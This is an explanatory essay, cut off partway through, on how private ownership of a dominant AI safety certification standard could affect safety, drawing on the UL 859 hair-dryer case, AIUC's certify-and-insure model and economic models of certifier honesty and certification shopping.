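# Private ownership of the dominant AI safety standard and its effect on safety

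## What it means to own a safety standard

A safety standard is a written set of requirements for checking a product or an organisation. Most people know standards only through safety marks, the small labels on plugs and smoke alarms that show the product has passed such a check. The owner of a standard is the body that controls the text of the requirements and decides when to change them and who may use the mark. It can be a government agency, a committee, a nonprofit or a company.

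Companies own several of the standards and certification marks that now exist for AI. In October 2026, the American accountants' institute joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, to offer a certification covering the business risks of AI systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Suppose one such company writes a safety standard, large buyers start to refuse AI systems without its mark, and the company earns a fee on every certificate. The company then helps decide how safe AI systems have to be, and it has a financial interest in the answer. Would the systems end up safer or less safe than if somebody else had owned the standard?

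### The chain behind a mark

People use hair dryers beside water, and the heating coil is bare wire carrying mains current, so a plugged-in dryer that falls into a full sink can kill the person who reaches for it. The American standard for this hazard is UL 859, from UL, a testing organisation founded in 1894. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011) quotes the standard's requirement that makers build a dryer to reduce the risk of shock when it is plugged in and under water, whether the switch is on or off. This is a performance requirement, so makers may choose how to meet it. In practice, they put a circuit interrupter in the plug that cuts the current within a fraction of a second.

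A laboratory then tests sample dryers against the requirement and writes a report. The report is only evidence. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, strictly separates testing from the later statement that the product complies. An auditor gathers more evidence, for instance by visiting the factory to see whether the dryers coming off the line match the sample. A certifier weighs all the evidence and decides whether to issue a certificate, which gives the maker the right to print the mark. Inspections usually continue afterwards, because a factory can change the parts it uses.

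Not every product goes through all of this, since a maker can also declare that its product complies. According to *The ABCs of Conformity Assessment*, from the electrical manufacturers' association NEMA, installation codes usually require outside certification for low-voltage distribution equipment, while makers of large transformers and their customers have long relied on declarations.

The last link is accreditation, in which an outside body checks the certifiers. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, accredits and audits private laboratories that certify products used at work. Accreditation gives some assurance that a laboratory is competent and impartial, but not that the standard's requirements are any good. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, if the standard for a coffee pot covers only the cord, a buyer learns nothing about the heating element even from an honest certificate.

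A body can own the text of a safety standard without being the only one that certifies products to it. When the Commission counted suppliers of dryers that complied with UL 859, it found 16 in UL's own directory and another 42 in the directory of Intertek, a competing certifier.

### What an owner controls, and where the money comes from

An owner may hold any or all of the following, and each can earn something.

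- **The text.** The owner can sell copies, as BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, does with the international standard for firms that certify AI management.
- **Revisions.** A new edition can oblige certified firms to pay for new tests. The owner also chooses the date, which is valuable knowledge for any firm that hears of it early.
- **The mark.** The owner can charge for the right to use it and for the inspections needed to keep it.
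- **Test methods.** The owner can run the tests itself or sell others the software and training to run them.
- **Approval of auditors.** The owner can charge auditors for a place on its list, or keep the list short and take a share of their fees.
- **Patents, sometimes.** If compliance requires a technique that the owner has patented, everyone who complies may owe a royalty.

At UL Solutions, the listed company that owns the UL mark, most of the money comes from certification. In UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025*, certification testing accounts for about 28% of revenue and ongoing certification for about 33%. On the revenue of $3,053 million that UL Solutions (2026) announced for the year, the two come to nearly $1.9 billion. The ongoing part is the more revealing one. To keep the mark, a customer must accept inspection and monitoring by UL Solutions itself, so a new certificate starts a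 stream of income. (These figures overstate what owning a standard is worth, since the company can test against more than 4,000 standards, many of them other people's.)

UL Solutions lists damage to its brand as a business risk, so it has a reason to certify honestly. It also lists any change that would force it to accept other firms' test results. That risk gives it a reason to keep competitors out, which has no obvious safety benefit.

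### Three kinds of company that might own one

Some owners only certify products. They earn their income from fees, and safety matters to them because repeated failures of certified products would damage their reputation and make the mark lose its value. UL Solutions comes close to this type, although it also sells software and advice.

Other owners also sell products that the standard covers. Such a firm may know better than anyone what is technically feasible, but it can also write the requirements around what its own product already does and leave competitors to pay for catching up. American trademark law has a partial remedy. It treats a label that an owner licenses to others whose goods meet its criteria as a certification mark. On a dishwasher, for example, the Energy Star mark shows that the machine met a government agency's energy criteria, while the LG logo shows who made it. The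 USPTO's guide *Certification mark applications* explains that an owner registering a certification mark must declare that it does not make or market the certified goods. The trademark statute, reproduced on GovInfo, allows the mark to be cancelled if the owner breaks this rule. According to the law firm Finnegan, the rule exists because an owner that sold goods under its own mark could not keep the criteria objective.

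However, the rule covers only goods that carry such a mark, and a firm can judge other firms' products without issuing one. According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, the company's Halos inspection laboratory examines partners' robots and vehicles and how these integrate with NVIDIA's own safety components. The American accreditation body ANAB (2026) has accredited the laboratory under the international standard for inspection bodies. The accreditation provides an outside check on how the laboratory works, but NVIDIA still has an interest in selling the components.

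The third kind of owner insures what it certifies. According to Zeltser, AIUC writes its framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Critics see a conflict of interest at every step, and Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit rating, where agencies took fees from the companies they rated and inflated ratings before the 2008 crisis. AIUC's founders answer that a careless certificate would cost them money, because they would have to pay the claims. This is a serious argument, and a firm that only certifies cannot make it. But it applies only to losses the policy covers. The insurer pays nothing for losses above the policy's limit, harms for which nobody can claim, or failures in certified systems whose makers bought no cover. An insurer can also accept a risky client and charge a higher premium.

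### Owners that are not companies

A government can own a standard and leave the checking to private firms, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does with Energy Star. A nonprofit can own one too, though it may still have a stake in the fees. UL Standards & Engagement, the nonprofit that publishes UL's standards, holds most of the voting power in UL Solutions, a company that sells testing and certification.

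A committee of affected parties writes a consensus standard under rules on balance, voting and appeal. The international definition that Carnahan and Phelps quote requires consensus, so a text that one company wrote alone would not count as a standard, though ordinary usage is looser. A committee makes it harder for one firm to skew the text in its own favour, but it takes time. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, counts quick updating as a big advantage of UL 3115, its outline of requirements for AI products, which has not yet become a full UL standard. Commercial interests also remain when a committee writes the standard. For example, BSI publishes the British edition of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and sells certification against it.

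Who owns the standard is a separate matter from who pays the certifier. A government agency owns the Energy Star mark, but a dishwasher maker that wants the mark still requests and pays for the test. This client-pays arrangement, in which the company being examined chooses and pays its examiner, invites certification shopping, the search for whichever certifier or standard offers the easiest pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose many authors include staff of AIUC and UL Solutions, proposes standard contract terms to stop AI companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Both remedies would make sense whoever owned the standard. If client-pays produces lax audits, they are not evidence against private ownership itself. Harm from a lack of competition, or from an owner's other lines of business,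 should likewise be distinguished from harm caused by private ownership.

### How a standard becomes hard to avoid

A voluntary standard becomes dominant when firms can no longer ignore it. Pressure from buyers is often enough to make this happen. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says AI firms seek a certificate partly because customers and procurement teams press them to. Insurers can add to the pressure. AIUC's co-founder told Fortune (2025) that AI systems that pass its audit could get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do. The voice company ElevenLabs became the first to hold a policy backed by the certificate, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

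Legislators and regulators can go further and cite the standard in law. In 2011 the Consumer Product Safety Commission declared any hand-supported hair dryer without the immersion protection in UL 859, or in its counterpart for salon dryers, a substantial product hazard. According to the commission's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers*, the United States must refuse such dryers entry. The rule cites a particular edition, with revisions up to June 2010, so UL cannot change the law by changing its text. Nevada's statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, instead requires businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the "current version" of the card industry's data security standard, as adopted by the industry's own standards council. When the council revises the standard, those businesses' legal duties change without a vote by legislators.

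The Nevada statute also protects a business that complies from owing damages for a data breach, unless its gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a comparable defence. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, explains that a defendant facing the state's attorney general can rely on substantial compliance with NIST's risk profile for generative AI or with "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework. A company-owned standard might qualify if it gained enough recognition, and that would be worth a great deal to its owner.

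### Measuring the effect on safety

A mark's effect on safety depends on four things. Stringency is how much safety the written standard requires. Fidelity is how reliably certificates go only to systems that meet it. Coverage is the share of risky systems that hold a certificate. Speed of revision is how soon the owner changes the requirements when new dangers appear.

The record of hair dryers shows most of these at work. The Commission counted reported electrocutions from dryers in contact with water:

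| Years | Protection required by UL 859 | Electrocutions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1986 | None | 110 | 15.7 |
| 1987–1990 | With the switch off (from October 1987) | 39 | 9.75 |
| 1991–1997 | With the switch on or off | 12 | 1.71 |
| 1998–2007 | With the switch on or off | 3 | 0.3 |

Deaths fell each time the requirement became stricter. They fell again after 1997 without a new requirement, probably because most dryers made before 1991 had gone out of use by then, so coverage among dryers in homes was still rising. By the time of the 2011 rule, the Commission estimated that more than 95% of dryers on sale complied. Speed also mattered, since 39 people died in the four years before the requirement for protection with the switch on took effect. There were also 30 recalls of unprotected dryers after 1991, which count against fidelity if the dryer carried a mark and against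 coverage if it never had one. This is a before-and-after comparison, and safer bathroom wiring spread over the same decades, so the whole decline cannot be attributed to the standard. The size and timing of the fall still make it likely that the standard caused much of it.

Strictness alone is a poor guide, as some invented numbers show. Take 1,000 AI systems, each of which would cause one unit of harm a year without any mark. The harm that a mark prevents is then

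*total harm × coverage × fidelity × the reduction in a system that truly complies.*

A strict standard cuts the harm from a complying system by 80%, but only 10% of systems hold the certificate, and 95% of those deserve it. It prevents 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 76 units of harm a year. A moderate standard cuts harm by only 30%, but 70% of systems hold the certificate, and 90% of those deserve it. It prevents 1,000 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 189 units, about two and a half times as much. The strict standard would have to cover about 25% of systems to prevent the same amount of harm.

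The result is easy to overturn. If the moderate standard's fidelity fell below about 36%, it would do worse than the strict one. It would also do worse if the few systems under the strict standard were the dangerous ones. If those systems caused half of all the harm, the strict standard would prevent 380 units. Coverage therefore has to be measured by the share of risk covered, and a mark that attracts mainly firms that were already careful achieves less than its number of certificates suggests. The result could also change if the moderate standard were never updated and lost half its effect each year as new kinds of failure appeared, while the owner of the strict one kept it current. The moderate standard would then prevent less harm each year from the third year on, and less in total by the fifth.

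A mark can also do harm if buyers see it and stop checking for themselves. In the moderate case, certified systems still cause 511 units of harm a year, and if careless use raised that by 37%, it would cancel the mark's whole benefit. Under the strict standard, they cause only 24 units, and careless use would have to more than quadruple that figure to cancel the benefit. False reassurance is therefore most dangerous when a mark is common and easy to earn.

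It is not known how much less careful buyers become when an AI system is certified. In a survey that BSI commissioned in early 2025, 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them, but more trust does not necessarily mean less checking. Slone describes a certificate as covering one version of a product, for one use, at one point in time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Unlike a hair dryer, an AI system can change after it is sold, so a buyer who trusts its certificate as they would an appliance's may be relying on one for a version that is no longer running.

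## Economic models of a profit-seeking certifier

Economists study certification by modeling a small market in which a firm sells certificates and everyone does whatever benefits them most. These models can show when cheating would be profitable, but not how often real certifiers cheat. In most of the models below, one profit-seeking firm both owns the standard and issues the certificates, which is roughly how AIUC works.

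A profit-seeking certifier has to decide how strict to make its standard and whether to reject applicants that fall short. Models of the first decision are mostly unfavourable to monopoly, but several models of the second favour it because a firm with a large and secure income has more to lose from a scandal.

### How high the owner sets the bar

In 1975 the economist Michael Spence examined how a monopolist chooses the quality of what it sells. His argument about products in general also applies to certificates. A firm that charges everyone the same price has to consider its marginal customer, the one who would leave if the price rose slightly. An improvement pays for itself only if that customer would pay more for it. Other customers may value it far more, but the price doesn't reflect this because they were buying anyway.

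Suppose that 100 AI developers buy a mark. Forty of them supply hospitals and banks, and sixty sell office software. The owner could add a tougher security test, which would raise its cost per certificate from $30,000 to $50,000. The developers value the mark as follows (the figures are invented):

| Developers | Value of the mark without the test | Value with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hospital and bank suppliers | $110,000 | $170,000 |
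| 60 office software firms | $100,000 | $105,000 |

On average the developers value the test at $27,000, more than the $20,000 it costs, so adding it would be worthwhile overall. But the owner makes more by leaving it out. Without the test, the owner can charge $100,000, sell to everybody and make $7 million. With the test, the owner would make $5.5 million by charging $105,000 and keeping all its customers, or $4.8 million by charging $170,000 and keeping only the first forty.

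The owner could also make the standard too strict, if the marginal customers were the ones who cared most about strictness. For AI, a standard that is too lax seems more likely, since developers who are unsure whether to buy certification probably have low-risk products and little use for a demanding test.

Much of this depends on the owner charging a single fee. If the owner could sell a basic mark at $100,000 and a stricter one at $160,000, the hospital and bank suppliers would take the stricter one, and the owner would make $8.6 million. Tiers should therefore reduce Spence's problem, but they do not help people who are not customers. Someone whose records leak from a certified system never paid a fee, and that person's loss may not be included in either the marginal or the average developer's valuation. A public owner would care about such losses, but, as Spence points out, a regulator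 needs to know the average valuation of quality, which market prices do not provide.

In Spence's model, customers can see the quality they are buying. Certification exists because buyers often cannot, so a certifier's owner must also choose how much to tell them. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that commits in advance to what it will reveal, facing sellers who know how good their products are. Over a range of such markets, a monopolist earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), a survey of the theory, describes the extreme version, in which every seller pays and gets the same uninformative rating.

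Sellers will pay for a certificate that tells buyers nothing if buyers would be suspicious of a product without one. Suppose the values of 100 products to buyers are spread evenly between nothing and $1 million. If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, its most profitable fee is $250,000. Sellers in the better half pay it, while the rest sell uncertified products at $250,000, the average for their half. The certifier collects $12.5 million. Now suppose that it gives every applicant the same pass, and that buyers treat anything without a pass as worthless. A product with the pass sells for the overall average of $500,000, and one without it sells for nothing, so every seller will pay up to $500,000. The certifier can collect $50 million while buyers learn nothing.

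Lizzeri also shows that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they learn. A rival can attract the sellers of the best products by offering to prove how good those products are, and once those sellers leave, the common pass is worth less to the remaining sellers.

Lizzeri's result assumes that quality is fixed, and that assumption matters most here. AI developers can spend money to make their systems safer, but they have little reason to do so for a certificate that everybody gets. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) argues against Lizzeri's result that a certifier has to reveal information if producers are to invest in quality, which makes informing buyers valuable to the certifier too. In *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, Albano and Lizzeri let producers choose their quality and find that a monopolist certifier gives buyers real but noisy information.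 A dominant AI safety mark would therefore probably tell buyers something, but less than its owner could reveal. The belief that an uncertified product must be bad also matters. Large buyers create the same effect when they refuse every system without the mark, so the more dominant a mark becomes, the less information it has to provide for its owner to charge a fee.

AI developers do not always know how safe their own systems are, and this changes the result. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) assumes that a seller learns its product's quality only by paying for the test, and can then hide a bad result. Buyers cannot tell a seller that hid its result from one that never took the test, so the option to hide is valuable and the certifier charges for it. The certifier makes the most money from a precise test at a high fee, which only some sellers buy. A designer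 who wanted buyers to know as much as possible would choose a less precise test, because the certifier would charge less for it and more sellers would take it and disclose the result.

This comparison bears unusually closely on ownership because a profit-seeking firm issues the certificates and sets the fee in both cases, and only the designer of the standard changes. Asseyer and Weksler point to credit ratings, which have about 20 grades and cover only about half of US municipal bonds, and to the Energy Star mark, which has three possible outcomes and covers 96% of American dishwashers. Bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways, so these are illustrations more than evidence. The model also measures how much buyers know but not harm. Still, it suggests that a company-owned standard could fail by being too demanding and expensive to cover most of the market.

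*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes an applicant who can choose among several certifiers, rather than the single one in the models above. Some certifiers are friendlier to applicants than others. The chosen certifier studies the product and may endorse it, refuse, or demand changes first. Users then decide whether to adopt the product. An endorsement from a tougher certifier is harder to get but worth more.

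Suppose that users adopt an AI system only if they think it at least 70% likely to be safe, and that developers can choose between a friendly certifier and a tough one. Both pass every safe system, but the friendly one also passes half of the unsafe ones, and the tough one passes a tenth of them. A well-known developer has a system that users consider 60% likely to be safe. It has an 80% chance of passing with the friendly certifier and a 64% chance with the tough one. A friendly pass would raise users' estimate to 75%, which is enough for them to adopt the system, so the developer goes to the friendly certifier. Users consider an unknown developer's system only 30% likely to be safe. A friendly pass would raise this to 46%, which is not enough, while a tough pass would raise it to 81%, so this developer has to go to the tough certifier.

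This is certification shopping, and it does little harm when users are well informed. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on the private choice when a product is mildly attractive. This result depends on users knowing how strict each certifier is and bearing the consequences of their own decisions. Neither is a safe assumption for AI. The companies with the strongest reputations also build many of the most capable systems, so the systems that could do the most damage might face the most lenient certifiers. *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli 2019) models certifiers that choose their own strictness and finds that the leader sets a high standard and the follower a minimum one. Buyers who cannot tell the two certifications apart do not benefit from the stricter one.

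Applicants have another kind of influence when they choose the test. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) conclude that simple pass/fail tests are then likely to dominate the market, and that a social planner could do better by raising the pass mark. Competition for applicants therefore does not reliably keep tests strict, though competition works well when informed buyers choose the test.

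### Whether the owner applies the bar honestly

A strict standard is of little use if failing applicants can get certificates anyway. Suppose that a system has failed and the certifier is considering passing it. The false pass would bring in an extra *F* now. There is a probability *p* that buyers find out. If they do, they stop trusting the mark, and the certifier loses its yearly profit, *π*, from next year onwards. Money that arrives later is worth less, so a dollar next year counts as *δ* dollars today, where *δ* (the discount factor) is below 1. The lost profits are then worth

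*δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ)*

and honesty pays only if the gain from cheating is no larger than the expected loss:

*F ≤ pδπ/(1 − δ)*.

A certifier with a yearly profit of $10 million and a discount factor of 0.9 values its future profits at nine years' profit, or $90 million. If the chance of losing this to exposure is 0.1, the expected loss is $9 million, so the certifier would turn down a gain of $5 million but accept one of $10 million. If a rival enters and halves its profit, the threshold falls from $9 million to $4.5 million. If the profit stays at $10 million but harms are so rare that the chance of exposure is only 0.02, the threshold falls to $1.8 million. With both changes, it is $0.9 million.

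Rare harms are the more worrying case for AI. A faulty hair dryer can kill somebody the first time it falls into a sink, but an AI agent with a serious flaw may work well for years. When it fails, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the certifier ignored the flaw, honestly missed it, or examined an earlier version without the flaw.

The discount factor reflects a firm's risk of failure as well as its impatience. It is lower for a startup that may run out of money, because the startup has less expected future profit to protect. At a discount factor of 0.7, with the original profit and chance of exposure, the threshold is about $2.3 million.

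*F* does not have to be a bribe. It can be a fee that the client pays only for a pass, a consulting contract, or simply the client's future business. This last form matters a great deal where a few companies dominate, as they do at the frontier of AI. Suppose that a client provides a share *s* of the certifier's profit and would leave for good if refused, while one false pass would keep it. The gain from passing it is then *sπ/(1 − δ)*. Putting this in place of *F* gives

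*s ≤ pδ*.

With the original numbers, the certifier stays honest only towards clients that provide 9% of its profit or less, and at the lower chance of exposure that limit falls to 1.8%. Keeping a client that provides a fifth of the profit would be worth $20 million, against an expected loss of $9 million. Making the certifier larger would not make it more honest if its big clients grew along with it, because the condition no longer depends on yearly profit.

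Credit rating agencies have faced this problem. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) cite a sample of subprime mortgage deals in which 12 arrangers did 80% of the business. Their model predicts that an agency will be more lenient towards an issuer that brings larger or repeated deals. Researchers have since tested this prediction on actual ratings.

#### A single honest certifier

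In the calculation above, a rival's entry made cheating more tempting. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) builds a theory of the industry on this effect. In the model, a new producer arrives in each period with a product whose quality only the producer knows. The certifier can either measure the quality perfectly or skip the inspection and offer a top grade for a bribe. Buyers discover the true quality after using the product, and if the certificate was false, they never trust that certifier again.

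His condition for honesty has the same form as the one above, with the chance of exposure set at 1. If quality is evenly distributed from 0 to 1, inspection costs nothing, and a bribe is worth its full value to the certifier, a monopolist would charge a fee of 0.25. At that fee, an uncertified product sells for 0.25 and one with a top grade for 1, so the maker of a poor product would pay up to 0.75 for a false top grade. The certifier's honest profit is 0.125 per period. The bribe equals six periods of that profit, so the certifier stays honest only if its discount factor is at least 0.857. If two certifiers share the work equally, each has half as much future profit to lose but the bribe is the same size, so the required discount factor rises to 0.923.

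Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. Competing certifiers would cut their fees, but buyers would distrust a certifier whose fee was too low to keep it honest. A single certifier with all the business can charge less than competing certifiers could and still be trusted.

The same reasoning explains why producers use an outside certifier. A producer that vouches for its own products risks only its own future sales, whereas a certifier that works for many producers would lose all their business if it cheated for one. Under the assumptions above, with three or more producers, an outside certifier can be honest in conditions where a producer vouching for itself cannot.

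He also finds that an honest certifier may need to charge more than the ordinary monopoly price. A higher fee leads more sellers to go without a certificate, which raises the average quality of uncertified products, so a bad producer gains less from a false grade. The gain in credibility is tiny in his example, where the best fee for honesty, about 0.29, lowers the required discount factor only from 0.857 to 0.854. The argument for having a single certifier is therefore much stronger than the argument for leaving its fees unrestricted.

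This model depends on buyers detecting false certificates. Stolper, whose own model allows for inflated certificates, singles out this assumption when he describes Strausz's work, and Strausz acknowledges that imperfect detection would require a more complicated theory. A monopoly makes honesty easier to sustain, but it cannot make up for false certificates rarely being detected. By a rough adjustment, if buyers caught only 2% of them, the single certifier in the example would need a discount factor of about 0.997 to stay honest.

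#### When other business helps and when it hurts

In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) also study a certifier with its reputation at stake, but reach a gloomier conclusion. After the subprime crisis, rating agencies argued that deliberate laxity would have been too dangerous for their reputations. Mathis and colleagues find that this argument holds only if an agency earns a large enough share of its income from sources other than rating complex products. If rating complex products is a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings.

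In the model, investors do not know whether the agency is committed to the truth or is honest only while honesty is profitable. Each accurate rating makes commitment look more likely and, as Jeon and Lovo explain, raises the fee that the agency can charge for a high rating. An opportunistic agency therefore rates accurately until its reputation is strong, then collects the higher fees for high ratings that are not deserved, so a spotless early record does not prove that an agency is committed to the truth.

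For AI, this favours certifiers whose owners have a lot of other business. Suppose the certifier with $10 million in yearly profit belongs to a testing company that makes another $90 million a year from ordinary products, and an AI scandal would cost the company $9 million of that. The company then has $19 million a year to lose, and its threshold for honesty rises from $9 million to $17.1 million. UL Solutions, which certifies everything from hair dryers to batteries, is in roughly this position. AIUC lacks this protection because it deals only in AI. The protection would weaken if AI came to provide most of a testing company's income, or if its other customers did not care how it handled AI agents.

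A company can also bribe a certifier by giving it other business. Strausz suggests that Enron rewarded Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its false accounts, with other lucrative work. After that scandal, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required American firms to separate auditing from consulting. Strausz warns that this could backfire, since it also took away future income that gave auditors a reason to stay honest. Income from unrelated customers provides that incentive too, without giving the company under examination a way to pay for a pass.

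Jeon and Lovo describe a model of theirs in which a patient monopolist can credibly commit to telling the truth, but an entrant that must reach a certain reputation within a limited time cannot. A startup that must win recognition for its mark before its funding runs out is in a similar position to the entrant.

#### Certification shopping

The applicant in Strausz's model uses at most one certifier, but in the model by Bolton and colleagues it can try two and withhold the rating it dislikes. The certifiers there are rating agencies, which set a fee, examine the investment and show its issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants that rating published, so a bad rating earns the agency nothing. The agency will therefore inflate its ratings whenever the fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation.

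Shopping among certifiers does damage even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each certifier wrongly passes an unsafe system 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can try only one certifier has a 10% chance of getting an unsafe system through. With two to choose from, the chance of at least one pass is 19%, and with five it is 41%. The certificate is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If the developer had to publish the results from two certifiers, the second would clearly help, because an unsafe system would pass both only 1% of the time. The harm comes from the applicant's ability to hide failures, so a single certifier that allows unlimited secret retests could do much the same damage.

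Some investors in the model understand this and discount the ratings accordingly. Others take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money or because a rule requires them to buy only highly rated assets. Issuers shop for ratings so they can sell to this trusting group at inflated prices. As a result, two truthful agencies produce a worse outcome than one, even though two ratings could have given investors more information. In AI, the trusting group might include purchasing staff who need a certificate before they can approve a contract.

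The model has an exception that matters for a dominant mark. Two truthful agencies do better than one agency that inflates its ratings, because inflation does more harm than ratings shopping. Bolton and colleagues also find that a duopoly would work better if every issuer had to buy both ratings than if issuers could choose. Investors would then get all the available information, and neither agency could gain by inflating its ratings.

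The temptation to inflate ratings also changes over time. Bolton and colleagues expect more inflation in a boom, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to expose a bad rating. Future profits discourage inflation at the start of a boom, when there are many good years to protect, but less so towards its end. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, add that competition for analysts also varies with the cycle. Such competition could seriously constrain AI certifiers, which need many of the same engineers as the companies they examine.

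### Why the models disagree about monopoly

The two models reach different results partly because they differ on whether a certifier can break its promise about what it will reveal. Lizzeri assumes it cannot, so the only danger is that it promises to reveal too little, and competition helps by making certifiers promise more. In Strausz's model the certifier can break its promise, and competition takes away the future profits that were keeping it honest. Both results can hold, because competing certifiers may promise a stronger standard than a monopolist would but apply it less scrupulously.

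According to *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* (2017), a second certifier has a disciplining effect when each seller uses only one, but can make matters worse when sellers hold several certificates. Bizzotto finds that competition can get issuers to put more effort into quality than a monopoly would when the agencies care little about their reputations, but that a monopoly gets more effort when they care a lot.

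The favourable view of monopoly has a weak point, which is that buyers must be able to abandon a monopolist they have caught cheating. A dominant safety mark may not leave them that option. The law may require the mark, or contracts may refer to it, or leaving may simply cost too much. *Intermediaries revisited* argues that a dominant certifier will let quality slip up to the point where users would rather bear the cost of switching. Suppose that exposure would cost the certifier only a share *k* of its profit. The condition for honesty becomes

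*F ≤ pkδπ/(1 − δ)*.

A monopolist with a yearly profit of $10 million that would lose a fifth of it after a scandal has a threshold of $1.8 million. The threshold would be the same if the monopolist stood to lose its whole profit but harms were five times rarer. A firm that is one of two rivals, each making $5 million, and would lose all its customers after a scandal has a threshold of $4.5 million. Under these numbers, the monopolist is more trustworthy than the rival only if a scandal would cost it more than half of its profit.

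Legal recognition can make *k* small. Jeon and Lovo describe an old dispute over whether rating agencies sell credible information or "regulatory licenses", meaning ratings that are valuable because financial rules favour highly rated bonds. They think both views are partly right, and note that the major agencies stayed powerful after the financial crisis had ruined their reputations. Opp, Opp and Harris (2010), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, reach a similar result in theory. Agencies generally publish informative ratings, but if the regulatory benefits of a high rating are large enough, they stop gathering information and sell inflated ratings. A legal defence for holders of an AI certificate would be such a benefit. It would raise what developers will pay for a false pass and reduce what the owner loses when one is discovered.

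In AI, one company could own the dominant standard while many certifiers compete to issue certificates, much as UL and Intertek both certify hair dryers to UL 859. This would combine Spence's problem with that of Bolton and colleagues, because the owner would face little pressure to make the standard stricter and applicants could shop for the laxest certifier. If the owner did all the certifying itself, applicants could not shop among certifiers, but the owner's honesty would depend on *k*. Competition among several standards would put more pressure on their owners to be strict, provided that buyers could tell the standards apart and applicants could not hide their failures.

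Most of these models take the profit motive as given and vary the number of firms, so we can learn little from them about private ownership itself. Mahenc (2015), in *Honest versus Misleading Certification*, varies the motive. His certifier cares about both its own revenue and social welfare, and it certifies products whose environmental quality consumers cannot observe. The more weight it puts on revenue, the stronger its incentive to mislead consumers, and it can be honest only if welfare matters more to it than profit. This result is much less favorable to private ownership than Strausz's, in which a certifier that cares only about profit can be perfectly honest. The results probably differ because Mahenc's consumers learn from labels and prices, while Strausz's can punish a certifier for its past conduct. The case for a private owner therefore depends heavily on how likely it is that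 somebody will notice a false certificate and be able to act on it.

### If the certifier bears the losses

An insurer that certifies what it insures does not have to wait for buyers to lose trust in it. If a false pass has a probability *q* of leading to a claim, and the certifier would pay out *L*, the condition for honesty becomes

*F ≤ pδπ/(1 − δ) + qL*.

In the earlier case of rare harms, the threshold was $1.8 million. A 2% chance of a $50 million claim raises it to $2.8 million (ignoring the delay before payment). This is a modest improvement, and it assumes that the certifier has the $50 million. A startup with $20 million in reserves and no financial backer can lose only $20 million, which lowers the threshold to $2.2 million. If other insurers have agreed to take on most of the loss, the deterrent is weaker still.

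Insurance has two advantages that the formula leaves out. The agency in Bolton and colleagues' model suffers only if investors discover that it lied, not if it makes an honest mistake. An insurer pays for honest mistakes too, which gives it a reason to buy better tests. It also has to pay even if its customers are locked in, so a dominant position does not weaken this incentive as it weakens the incentive to protect a reputation.

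Bearing losses can also affect how strict the owner makes the standard. In the example of the 100 developers, the owner left out a $20,000 test because its marginal customers did not value it. If the test reduced the owner's expected claims by $25,000 per certificate, the owner would add it even if no customer valued it. But the owner would still leave out a test that prevented $200,000 of harm to people outside the policy if it prevented no insured losses.

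Liability without an insurance contract may work less well. *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, by Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, models organisations that need a certifier to vouch for their statements and sometimes gain from lying, and certifiers that can make honest mistakes. If the organisations need certification so badly that they will buy it at almost any price, as a developer would if it could not sell without a dominant mark, making certifiers more liable for mistakes reduces outsiders' trust. This is probably because liable certifiers have to make their contracts contingent on the outcome, and a certifier that earns more when it signs has a stronger motive to sign. In the same paper, putting the liability on the organisation that made the false statement strongly deters false statements and raises outsiders' trust.

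## Lock-in and licence fees in electronics

A telephone becomes more useful as more people get one, which economists call a network effect. Network effects are common in electronics because devices have to work together. A memory chip must match the computer it goes into, and a charger must fit the phone. When most of a market has built its products around one standard, a firm that leaves on its own loses compatibility with the rest. It may also have to pay switching costs, such as new equipment, tests or training. Network effects and switching costs keep users with a standard they might otherwise leave, and let whoever controls it ask for higher licence fees.

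Electronics companies have fought over licence fees for decades, often in court, so there are public figures for what some owners asked for and what they were allowed to keep.

### Cheap at first

Companies have little reason to spend money promoting a standard that nobody owns, because their competitors would share the benefit. An owner can expect to earn the money back. *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) models owners who accept early losses in the hope of profiting once their standard is dominant.

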